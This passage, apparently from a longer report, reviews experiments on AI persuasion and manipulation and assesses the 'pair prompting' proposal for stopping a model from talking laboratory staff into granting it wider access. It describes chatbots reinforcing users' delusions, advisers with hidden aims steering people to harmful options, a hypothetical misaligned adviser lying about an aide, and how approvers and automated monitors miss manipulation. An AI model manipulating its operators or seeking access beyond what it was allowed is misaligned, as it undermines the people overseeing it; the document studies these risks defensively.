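*DelusionEval* (2026) runs a more controlled version of the newspaper's test. It gives models real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and varies how much of the earlier exchange they receive. Models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time when users expressed suicidal thoughts. The rate rose to 41.1% when 350 more messages of history preceded the same conversation. Newer and larger models did not consistently do better.

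The effect varies by model. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, from an invented user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised a possible mental health problem on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Four models never raised one. Both tested versions of GPT-5.1 recognized the problem but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. A companion may likewise see that something is wrong and still not stop the session.

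These experiments measured chatbots. People are different, because a colleague who has followed a conversation can remember how it began, get tired of it, or go home and think. Still, Louis was at a similar disadvantage to the models in the newspaper's test, because each new claim reached him as the next step in a story he had already half accepted. Controlled experiments on allies and dissent can show more directly how a companion's agreement or doubt affects someone's judgment.

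Outsiders often fail as well. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such an episode for *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Some had rejected the concerns of family members and others around them. The security experts who ignored Brooks were also outsiders, and ChatGPT explained away their silence. When Brooks himself asked Gemini, it gave him an explicit answer with reasons.

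When a person will not ask for help, someone else needs the power to interrupt. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her parents could take the phone and get medical help, but they discovered the conversation late. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the chatbot may have been only part of the cause.

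OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. If software and then human reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm, the company sends that person a short alert without any of the chat. The contact can then check on the user with a fresh perspective. But the feature covers only self-harm, so an alert would not have gone to Louis while Brooks was writing to the National Security Agency.

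Brooks's experience suggests that an AI laboratory should keep one colleague out of the conversation. Before acting on an unusual claim or request from a model, the operator would describe it to this person, who would not have read the transcript and could refuse. But like an approver in another building, the colleague would hear the case from an operator who may already believe it. Gemini also relied on Brooks's own summary, but a high-school dropout's formula that could break the world's encryption sounds implausible however it is described. The researcher's request to open a second server to find a fault would sound routine.

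## Experiments on AI persuasion and on whether company protects

Nobody had instructed the chatbots to win Lemoine and Brooks over. In an experiment, researchers can give an AI system a position to argue for, assign people to it at random and measure how far those people's views move. Almost all such experiments put one person alone with the system, as the AI-box games did. Psychologists have studied for much longer how a companion changes what people do under pressure, mostly in studies where humans applied the pressure.

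### AI against champion debaters

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, putting their plans on record before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Their discussion partner was either an AI model or a person, and participants did not learn which. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further participants moved towards the proposal than the control group did. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving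 information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues selected one group through a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy proposals by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best four in each of these three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

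| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points on average, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. That is a large effect for a 15-minute conversation, but about half of the opponents still did not support the proposal.

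### Why the AI won

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool meant to close the gap. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect grew by only about one point, which may be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

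The other approach was to slow the AI down. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to the debaters' message length. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers gave each one a new target every day:

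*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters averaged 54 words and the model had averaged 60 halfway through, its next target would be (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words.

Under these limits, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached champion debaters. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points.

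Hackenburg and colleagues think the full-speed AI won because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The figure was 75% for accurate claims alone, which suggests that false claims helped too. But group averages usually show a closer fit than individual conversations do, and slowing the AI down changed the pace and length of its messages as well as the number of claims. The evidence that speed and volume together made the AI more persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence that the number of claims alone did.

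Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A second person reading the same long answer would probably miss the same false claims, unless one of the two stopped to check them.

An AI company could apply the result even to an operator working alone, by limiting the length of any argument a model writes for wider access. The limit would help because a tired researcher can check three claims but not 37.

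### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change an opinion in a survey without giving anything up. Eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who did.

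The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the canvassers, because they had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive when they speak or meet face to face. This matters little for an AI company, because its staff already deal with models mainly through text.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

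The fading would be less reassuring for guarding a model than for protecting elections, because an operator who is persuaded for only one evening can open a server before the effect fades. The follow-up also can't show how much of the effect would remain after a single night, which a company would need to know before relying on an overnight delay.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that hid their goals, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, which openly argued for a position. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with other people. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that would make the buyer dependent on them.

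Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. The first was neutral and tried to help them choose well. The second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Sabour and colleagues express the differences as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions:

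*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

For 61.4% and 28.3%, this gives 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The other three comparisons with the neutral assistant gave values between 0.64 and 0.68. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the purchases, but those percentages do not fit the effect size.)

The list of tactics made no significant difference to how many people switched. An undisclosed aim, which the researchers had given the model, was enough to get people to switch. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is safe to talk to just because nobody taught it to manipulate.

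Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of those with the second assistant and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The explicit tactics may have made the manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective.

The participants had no money at stake and little reason to investigate before choosing. Even with the neutral assistant, more than a quarter of the purchase decisions moved to a harmful option. The fairest measure of the hidden aim's effect is therefore the difference from the neutral assistant, which was about 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario.

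### From survey volunteers to laboratory staff

Neither set of experiments tested people whose job is to examine AI models. Such people know that a model may flatter or deceive them, and they may have more expertise in the subject than the model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, knowing more about an issue gave only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. However, knowing about a British political issue is different from knowing how language models mislead people.

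Participants also didn't have to break a serious rule or risk anything to change their mind about a policy or give 20 pence to a charity. An operator who grants forbidden access might lose their job and, in the worst case, would release a dangerous system. Fear of these consequences would probably stop many people who would find the same arguments persuasive in a survey, but it would be less likely to stop someone who had come to believe the access was harmless.

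The conversations were also short. Laboratory staff may work with a model for weeks, and in that time they could come to trust it and it could learn what appeals to them. Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, with a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues that found only small benefits. Long contact could also make a model less persuasive, because staff would see more of its mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects build up over repeated conversations.

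### One ally against a majority

In an experiment reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the social psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among six to eight others and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. But the other students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time in those rounds, although about a quarter never did.

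One truthful partner in the group cut participants' errors by about three quarters. Participants felt warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the group. They may have underestimated how much they needed him, and operators who are sure they could resist an AI model alone may be making the same mistake.

A dissenting partner reduced errors even when wrong. In another version, the partner chose a line even further off than the majority's, and participants' errors still fell to 9%. When the partner was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority, errors fell by only about a third. A colleague who objects to opening the second server might therefore make it easier for the researcher to refuse, even if the colleague's reason is mistaken.

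Asch also tested what happens when support disappears. While a partner answered correctly for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 participants made no errors. When the partner then began agreeing with the majority, participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean. A skeptical colleague who is won over could therefore do more harm than one who leaves.

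A single wrong companion had little influence on such an easy question. Participants who faced one opponent gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for two opponents and 31.8% for three. In a pair, an operator whose colleague sides with the model faces one opponent, or perhaps two if the model counts. But judging whether a test needs a second server is much harder than judging the length of a line, and people generally rely more on others when they are unsure.

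### Peers who refuse, obey or take over the switch

In Asch's experiments the pressure came from the group itself, but in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) it came from an authority outside the group of peers, which is closer to two colleagues facing a persuasive AI. Milgram told participants they were helping with research on memory and had them give a man in the next room an electric shock for each mistake, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. As he protested and demanded to be let out, the experimenter insisted that the participant continue. Of the 40 participants, all men, 26 went up to 450 volts.

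Milgram then added two supposed fellow participants. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and both stayed in the room. The experimenter told the real participant to carry on alone. Four of 40 continued to the end. By the time the second supposed participant had refused, 25 real participants had stopped, compared with eight at the same point in the original version.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results of all 23 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, several of which varied what the participant's companions did.

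| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter's orders | 26 of 40 |
| Two peers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two peers obey and urge the participant on | 29 of 40 |
| A peer gives the shocks while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| No orders; two peers propose ever higher shocks, but the lowest of the three proposals counts | 7 of 40 |
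| No orders and no peers; the participant chooses the level | 1 of 40 |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and 26 of 40 participants went to the end the first time and 20 the second. The rise from 26 to 29 with obedient peers is half that difference, but the fall to four is much larger. Milgram suggested that obedient peers had little effect because the experimenter had already swayed nearly everyone who would yield to pressure.

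The result of 37 out of 40 is a warning about dividing a task between two people. The participants still helped to hurt the man, but someone else pressed the switch. Two-party authorization can divide an action in a similar way. An operator who writes a request may feel that the approver is responsible for the decision, while the approver may assume that the operator has already checked the request.

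In the version where the lowest proposal counted, any participant could keep the shocks down without persuading anyone. Most used this power at some point, even though two peers kept pushing for stronger shocks. That is encouraging for a rule that lets either of two people block an action. But seven participants went along with their peers up to the maximum shock, compared with one who chose that level when deciding alone, so a veto may be less useful when a colleague presses its holder not to use it.

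Milgram listed several reasons why the refusing peers were so effective. They gave participants the idea of refusing, confirmed their suspicion that the shocks were wrong, and showed that refusal had no terrible consequences. Participants who continued also had to give each further shock in front of two people who disapproved. Like Asch's participants, Milgram's played down this influence. Of the 36 who stopped, 27 said they would have done so without the peers' example, although only 14 of 40 participants stopped when there were no refusing peers.

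A two-person rule provides only one companion, while Milgram used two. In a partial repeat of the experiments published in 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger had a single peer refuse before the participant had given any shocks, and found no significant effect. The two results are hard to compare because Burger's peer refused less dramatically than Milgram's had, and Burger stopped the experiment at 150 volts. Still, they make it risky to assume that one quiet objection would be as powerful as two people walking away from the controls.

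Haslam and colleagues note that archival research has found discrepancies between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory, and that scholars disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word. Milgram's experimenter also gave orders, whereas an AI system has no authority over an operator and would have to offer reasons. A peer's refusal may be less effective against a good argument than against an order that the participant already wanted to disobey.

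### A skeptical companion in a chat with an AI

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) comes closer to the situation of two operators, except that the participant's companion was also an AI. In the study, 480 people in Japan chatted with a model that promoted healthy eating. A quarter of them faced the model alone. The others were joined by a chatbot called Yuu, which seemed to be hearing the same advice.

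Yuu began by raising doubts in all three versions. In two of them it agreed in the third of five exchanges, and in the other it never agreed. Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant about everyday habits beforehand in one of the versions where it agreed and in the one where it didn't. Participants rated their eating habits before the experiment and their intentions afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5.

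When Yuu held out, participants' ratings rose by 0.36 points less than when people were alone with the persuader. When Yuu gave in after a friendly chat, ratings rose by about 0.27 points more than for people alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Yuu gave in without the chat, ratings rose slightly less than for people alone, also not a significant difference. Sasaki and Inaba's main result, that a companion who gives in makes persuasion more effective, comes from comparing a companion who gives in with one who holds out.

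Milgram found the same imbalance. In both experiments, a companion who resisted protected people, while one who gave in did not clearly leave them worse off than being alone. If this held for operators, adding a second person would be fairly safe, because a firm companion would help and a weak one would do little harm. But neither experiment was large enough to rule out moderate harm from a companion who gives in.

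The timing gives some reason for caution. Participants were less accepting than people on their own while Yuu voiced doubts, but their acceptance jumped in the same exchange in which Yuu agreed. Ratings also rose by 0.43 points more when Yuu had made friendly chat with the participant before giving in than when it had not. An operator may therefore be more likely to follow a friend who is won over than a near-stranger.

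Participants had no reason to guard against advice to eat regular meals, because it is good advice. They also knew that Yuu was a chatbot, and a human colleague might have more influence. A colleague could also be right or wrong about the matter in ways that a scripted companion could not. The private warnings from a second AI model in *LLM Wardens* are better evidence on manipulation, but that model was there to give warnings, and the persuader was not also trying to influence it.

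### Second opinions and group decisions

Other experiments have used an AI that makes mistakes but doesn't try to persuade anyone. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's recommendation. Some also saw another person's opinion. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, a second opinion on every review made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers but more likely to reject its right ones. In the first experiment, overall accuracy did not change significantly and decisions took longer.

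The effects were similar when Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinion to another AI, so its content mattered more than its source. In a third experiment, 336 participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This option would be little use against a skilled manipulator, because the people who most need a second opinion may see no reason to ask for one.

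A check that blocks as many good answers as bad ones isn't worth using for routine work, but it may be worth using for decisions to widen a model's access. Wrongly refusing access to the second server delays the researcher by perhaps a week, while wrongly granting it may be impossible to undo. A company could reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one wrong approval.

Groups that discuss a decision resemble a pair of operators even more closely. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used AI advice to judge whether offenders would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer by one measure, and the groups were also more willing to credit the AI for correct decisions. Again, the AI was not trying to mislead them.

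*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI supported dissent by giving counterarguments to 48 people, in groups of four where some members had more power than others. People in such groups may keep quiet for fear of exclusion. A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, but the others may not take the objections seriously, and the role can make the person unpopular. Both problems could arise if an AI company told one of two operators to be the skeptic.

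### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to face a persuasive or deceptive AI either alone or with a human colleague and compared how often they give in. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of AI participants in group discussions, notes that researchers know very little about how such systems influence groups. It cites earlier work in which a model's persuasive voice made it harder for people to think independently even when they had noticed its flaws.

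A basic version would need few people. Suppose a model could persuade 60% of lone operators to break a laboratory rule. If both members of a pair had to agree and each decided independently, it would persuade only 36% of pairs. An experiment with 65 lone operators and 65 pairs, 195 people in all, would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the members of a pair mostly swayed each other and the rate fell only to 50%, the same chance of detection would require about 385 lone operators and 385 pairs.

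Making the test realistic would be harder than finding participants. Participants would need relevant training, a rule they took seriously and several weeks with the model. The researchers would also have to deceive them about the purpose without causing harm. A third group could work alone but need approval from a colleague who had not seen the conversation. Comparing that group with the pairs would show whether the second person is more useful taking part in the conversation or staying out of it.

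## A proposal for AI laboratories: two people in every conversation

A few writers have designed rules for pairs, although nobody has compared pairs with lone operators. The most explicit rules are in *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, the essay that recommends pair prompting. It appeared on July 23, 2025, according to LessWrong's *AI Persuasion*, an index of posts on the subject. LessWrong credits it to niplav, a user of the site, and Anthropic's model Claude. By niplav's account, Claude helped develop and criticize the ideas but wrote none of the text. The essay drew one comment, so the design has had little public scrutiny.

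Three months earlier, Kori (2025) had suggested a looser pairing in *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*. Two operators would work on the same question with the same model and record their findings separately, and a serious discrepancy would lead to another check. niplav's version is stricter because one person controls what the other reads.

### Staff who talk to the model and can do nothing else

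The essay's top recommendation is to create a new job, the "model whisperer." Model whisperers would be the only people who talk to a newly trained model. They would have no other relevant access to the company's systems, so they could not write code for those systems or change anyone's permissions. Other employees could talk to the model only after the company had finished checking it for superpersuasion, and they would have to wait again if the company then modified it.

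The researcher who considered opening the second server at one in the morning both talked to the model and controlled access, which this rule forbids. If a model won over a whisperer, who cannot open anything, the whisperer would still have to convince an engineer whom the model had never addressed.

Whisperers keep one kind of influence, since the rest of the company learns about the model partly from them. A whisperer who had come to sympathize with a dangerous model could describe it as harmless. They might also act on that sympathy years later in a more powerful post, so niplav would never transfer them to another position in the company, especially one that involves handling model weights or setting the company's long-term direction. Having no route to other jobs at the company may put off the people best suited to the role.

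An appendix sets out hiring rules that follow the personnel chapter of NIST's catalogue of safeguards. Applicants would need low neuroticism, resistance to stress and a personal and family history of good mental health. The company might also prefer people with little or no online presence, so that the model could not identify them, and people with unusual backgrounds, whose psychology is harder to guess. It would screen staff again every few months. US law generally bars employers from asking about family medical history, so an American company would probably have to drop the family history requirement.

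Whisperers would lose the post within 24 hours if they tried to get around the limits, gain access to infrastructure or weights, or bring in anyone else to talk to the model. Lemoine would have broken the last rule by introducing LaMDA to a lawyer.

### One session, step by step

Pair prompting borrows from pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code. Both partners would be whisperers, and niplav adds that they should have very different backgrounds, including gender and ethnicity, so that an appeal that works on one is less likely to work on the other. They should also be unable to talk to each other directly. One of them, here called the approver, must approve each of the model's replies before the other, the writer, sees it.

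Suppose the model that asked for the second server is talking with people for the first time. Ordinary programs and weaker AI models have already tested it, so the company knows something about it before anyone reads its replies.

The writer types a question about a fault in a test. A weaker model rewords the question to remove phrasing that might reveal the writer's mood or identity. The new model keeps no memory of either whisperer between sessions, so it cannot build on what it learned about them before.

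The weaker model then rewords the reply to remove persuasive phrasing. The company does not train the new model on people's reactions to these reworded replies, presumably because the model could learn which appeals survive the rewording. Such training could also teach the model to target the more easily swayed partner in a pair. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

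The writer sees the reworded reply only after the approver has read and released it. The writer sends less than one message every four minutes, and after an hour both take an hour's break. These limits give them time to think and make it harder to become absorbed in the conversation, as Brooks did. Kori's limits are tighter, at 30 minutes per session and two hours a day.

A few replies later, the model's output includes a request for access to the second server. The approver can withhold the reply, and then the writer never reads the argument. If the approver releases it, the writer still cannot open the server. The request must go to an engineer, who can check it against the test plan.

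This order of reading protects only the writer. The approver sees every reply unscreened, including those too manipulative to pass on. Swapping roles between sessions would share the exposure, but both people would then spend some time in the more dangerous role.

In early testing the whisperers would use only text. Images would come next, followed by audio, video, and finally video with sound. The company could also restrict the model's output to mathematical proofs, code and scientific writing, which would give it less opportunity to be charming. The essay proposes a limit on how often the whisperers send messages but no maximum length for the replies. That may be a gap, because the AI that lost its lead over coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was limited in both message length and speed.

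### If nobody can spot manipulation

The design rests on three assumptions about persuasion. The first is that neither other people nor automated systems can easily detect it. niplav gives this a probability of only 45% and notes that many more safeguards would become possible if it were false.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with the approver's job, because someone who cannot recognize manipulation cannot filter it out and will release the harmful replies along with the rest. The second person's value would then be the ability to withhold consent. If both partners must agree before anything happens, an unconvinced partner can refuse without having to identify the manipulation.

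But whisperers have little to consent to, because the proposal has removed their other powers. To use the second person in this way, a company would have to give the pair a joint decision, such as signing the report that opens the model to other staff. It could also tell the approver to hold back every request for wider access, even those that look honest, so that the approver wouldn't need to be good at spotting manipulation.

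Evidence published since the essay supports the assumption only in part. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with an AI model that in some cases had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. An approver relying on such methods might stop clumsy attempts at manipulation and still release effective ones.

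*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 150 participants in which a separate program looked for manipulative patterns in an AI's replies. Its exploratory analyses suggest that recognizing manipulation and resisting it do not always go together. An approver who reads every message in full might therefore notice manipulation and still be swayed by it.

Other results are evidence against the assumption, at least for current models. In *LLM Wardens*, the warnings that protected people came from a second AI model, and in simulations even models much weaker than the manipulator gave useful protection. However, the warnings also reduced the success of genuine advice by 8.6 percentage points in the study with people.

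An observer's ability to detect manipulation seems to depend heavily on what they can check. In a preliminary test in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), AI judges generally spotted manipulation on factual questions when they had the source documents, but not without them. A company could therefore give the approver the test logs and the list of permitted access, as well as the conversation. If the approver can detect manipulation with these records, they would be a real safeguard, although a second AI model might do much of the same checking more cheaply.

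### If a persuaded person can persuade others

The second assumption is that the effect does not spread. If the model persuades Alice, she does not gain the ability to persuade Bob in the same way. The essay allows for one borderline case, in which Alice learns something she feels compelled to tell as many people as possible.

People drawn in by chatbots often try to tell others. Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were writing posts for LessWrong about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to language models. Many of these posts end up in the site's section for rejected posts. The moderators read this material every day without adopting the belief, which gives the assumption some support in the case of strangers.

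Brooks's friend Louis is a closer counterexample. Brooks didn't need to become more persuasive to draw him in, because he could forward ChatGPT's replies. In pair prompting, both partners already read the replies. A colleague's trust may add to the effect. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, participants became more accepting when their companion gave in.

If the assumption is false, winning over the first partner makes it much easier to win over the second, and the pair protects the company little better than one person would. The engineer who receives their joint request is also at greater risk of being persuaded, because two trusted colleagues vouch for it.

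Keeping the partners apart guards against the effect spreading from one to the other. If the effect could not spread, they could talk freely and would catch more ordinary mistakes. But the separation probably ends with the session. Two people who share such an unusual job will want to discuss it afterward, unless the company keeps them from knowing who their partner is.

### If a single message is enough

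The third assumption is that persuasion takes time. The essay describes a range of methods, from the gradual method of a con artist to a model finding the human equivalent of an "adversarial example", an input constructed to make an AI model malfunction. It compares this human equivalent to an optical illusion that would affect thinking in general instead of sight.

Caplan's remark that no ten words could make him kill himself concerns this second extreme. niplav readily agrees if the words come from the 20,000 most common in English. There are about 10⁴³ such sequences, but they all consist of words that people see every day. niplav is uneasy about ten strings of ten arbitrary characters from the world's writing systems, and much more uneasy about five seconds of unrestricted sound. This is one reason to begin with text, although a filter that allowed only ordinary words would give more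 protection.

If one message could take control of a reader, it would affect the approver first. The approver would release the message, the writer would read it, and the model would control both partners within minutes, before the hourly break. Rewording might destroy the effect, and the whisperers would still lack the access to open anything themselves.

No experiment described so far has found anything like this in people. But a gradual effect could still occur within an hour-long session, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders needed only about 15 minutes. The time limits seem better suited to preventing the kind of absorption seen in Brooks than to protecting against a single well-argued request.

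### The dispute over superpersuasion

The essay does not argue that superpersuasion is possible. Skeptics see little sign of it in history. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and nobody has shown that they could have won over whatever audience they faced. Hypnosis depends largely on the subject's willingness. Some skeptics also doubt that a model can learn superpersuasion from text, which shows what people tend to say but gives no practice in changing their minds.

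*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now. It recommends more work on long-term influence, especially dependence on AI companions, and suggests that other defenses against dangerous AI will do more good.

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing argues that skeptics are wrong to picture a salesman with an irresistible pitch. Rushing's example is a politician whose AI adviser has been right for months, including about an infrastructure bill, where ignoring its advice cost $40 million. When the adviser falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal, it uses the same helpful tone as in its true reports. Staff memos and outside reports seem to confirm the claim, but they come from the same AI. The politician has good reasons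 to believe the adviser and no particular reason to investigate.

One reader objected that human experts already push their own agendas when they advise politicians, and democracies survive it. The reader thought the real problem was the temptation to defer to a competent adviser, which has little to do with the adviser's skill at persuasion. Rushing replied that an AI would have more influence than human advisers over what decision-makers read. The two largely agree about the danger but disagree about what to call it and how capable an AI would have to be to pose it.

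Pair prompting is better suited to the salesman than to the trusted adviser. A model that forgets its whisperers after each session cannot build trust with them through months of good advice. But it could be honest with them, pass the checks, and start earning trust later, when the company lets other staff use it every day. If manipulation is as hard to detect as the essay assumes, those checks would be a weak guarantee in any case.

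### A narrow range, and the price of covering it

A second objection is that the rule helps only against models in a middle range of persuasiveness, such as the "mildly" superpersuasive ones the essay is about. It is unnecessary if a model can't persuade a careful professional, and it fails if the model can persuade any two people in an hour. Nobody knows how wide the range between those limits is. A model that plans well enough to manipulate its testers may also have found an easier way to escape through the software.

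The best reply is that a company cannot know how persuasive a new model is until people have interacted with it. Automated tests can narrow the uncertainty, but the people who write them cannot test for an appeal they haven't thought of. But niplav advises against training or deploying models that a company suspects of being far more persuasive. The danger is that a company will treat having two people in each conversation as permission to go ahead with such a model.

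The expense and delay are easier to estimate. If two whisperers alternate hours of conversation and rest, they have four hours of contact in an eight-hour day and send fewer than 60 messages. In two weeks of work they would send fewer than 600, a number that a single impatient researcher could send in a few days. The delay matters more than the two additional salaries, which are a trivial expense for a company that spends heavily on training a model.

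The delay would also recur, because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training. After each change, ordinary staff would lose access to the model until the company had checked it again. Under competitive pressure, managers would be tempted to call a change too small to need a new check.

The pair may also be worse at catching mistakes. The US Air Force wants both members of a team to know the job well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. The company would choose whisperers for emotional stability and unusual backgrounds, then bar them from the engineering work that would help them judge a technical answer. Requiring the two to differ in gender and ethnicity may not help, because they may still share the belief that matters most, for instance that a helpful model is a safe one. That requirement could also conflict with discrimination law.

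These objections are much weaker if the rule covers only first contact, when the company knows least about the model and few people need to use it. Levy and colleagues, whose eight experts disagreed sharply about how effective AI persuasion would be, suggest deploying cheap safeguards widely instead of first estimating the risk in every situation. Barring the people who talk to a new model from changing its permissions is cheap, but staffing every conversation with two people for the life of the model would be expensive.

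### A weaker model in place of the human

Such safeguards are difficult to test, so niplav suggests an experiment that uses only AI models. A fixed, weaker model would play the human, and developers would use reinforcement learning to train a stronger one to steer the conversation to a chosen outcome as quickly or reliably as possible. They could then add a safeguard and measure how much harder the steering becomes. To test pair prompting, they would use two weaker models, one to approve the replies and another to read them.

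Researchers have since built both halves of this test separately. *LLM Wardens* reports 16,212 simulated interactions with AI models, in which capable manipulators reached their hidden goals 34.7% of the time. Warning models cut this to 12.3%, a reduction of about 65%, compared with 54% in the study with people. The scenarios differed, so the two figures may be close by chance, but the simulation and the study with people both found that warnings reduced manipulation.

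*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model in training only for shifting another model's beliefs raised the number of distinct dishonest or coercive strategies it used per game by more than 25% and more than quadrupled its fabrications. The test would therefore require a company to create a more manipulative model than it started with, and to guard that one too. The test might also reward the wrong defense, because an approver with access to the facts can catch a fabrication but may miss a misleading selection of true statements.

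A more basic limit, which the essay itself acknowledges, is that the stronger model would probably find inputs that exploit quirks of the weaker one but have no effect on people (niplav puts the chance at 65%). A safeguard could then score well by blocking strange strings of text that no human would have fallen for. Two copies of the same weaker model would also share every quirk, so the approver would fail whenever the reader did. Two different models would help, but neither would get tired, worry about a deadline or want to please a colleague.

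## Where AI developers require two people today

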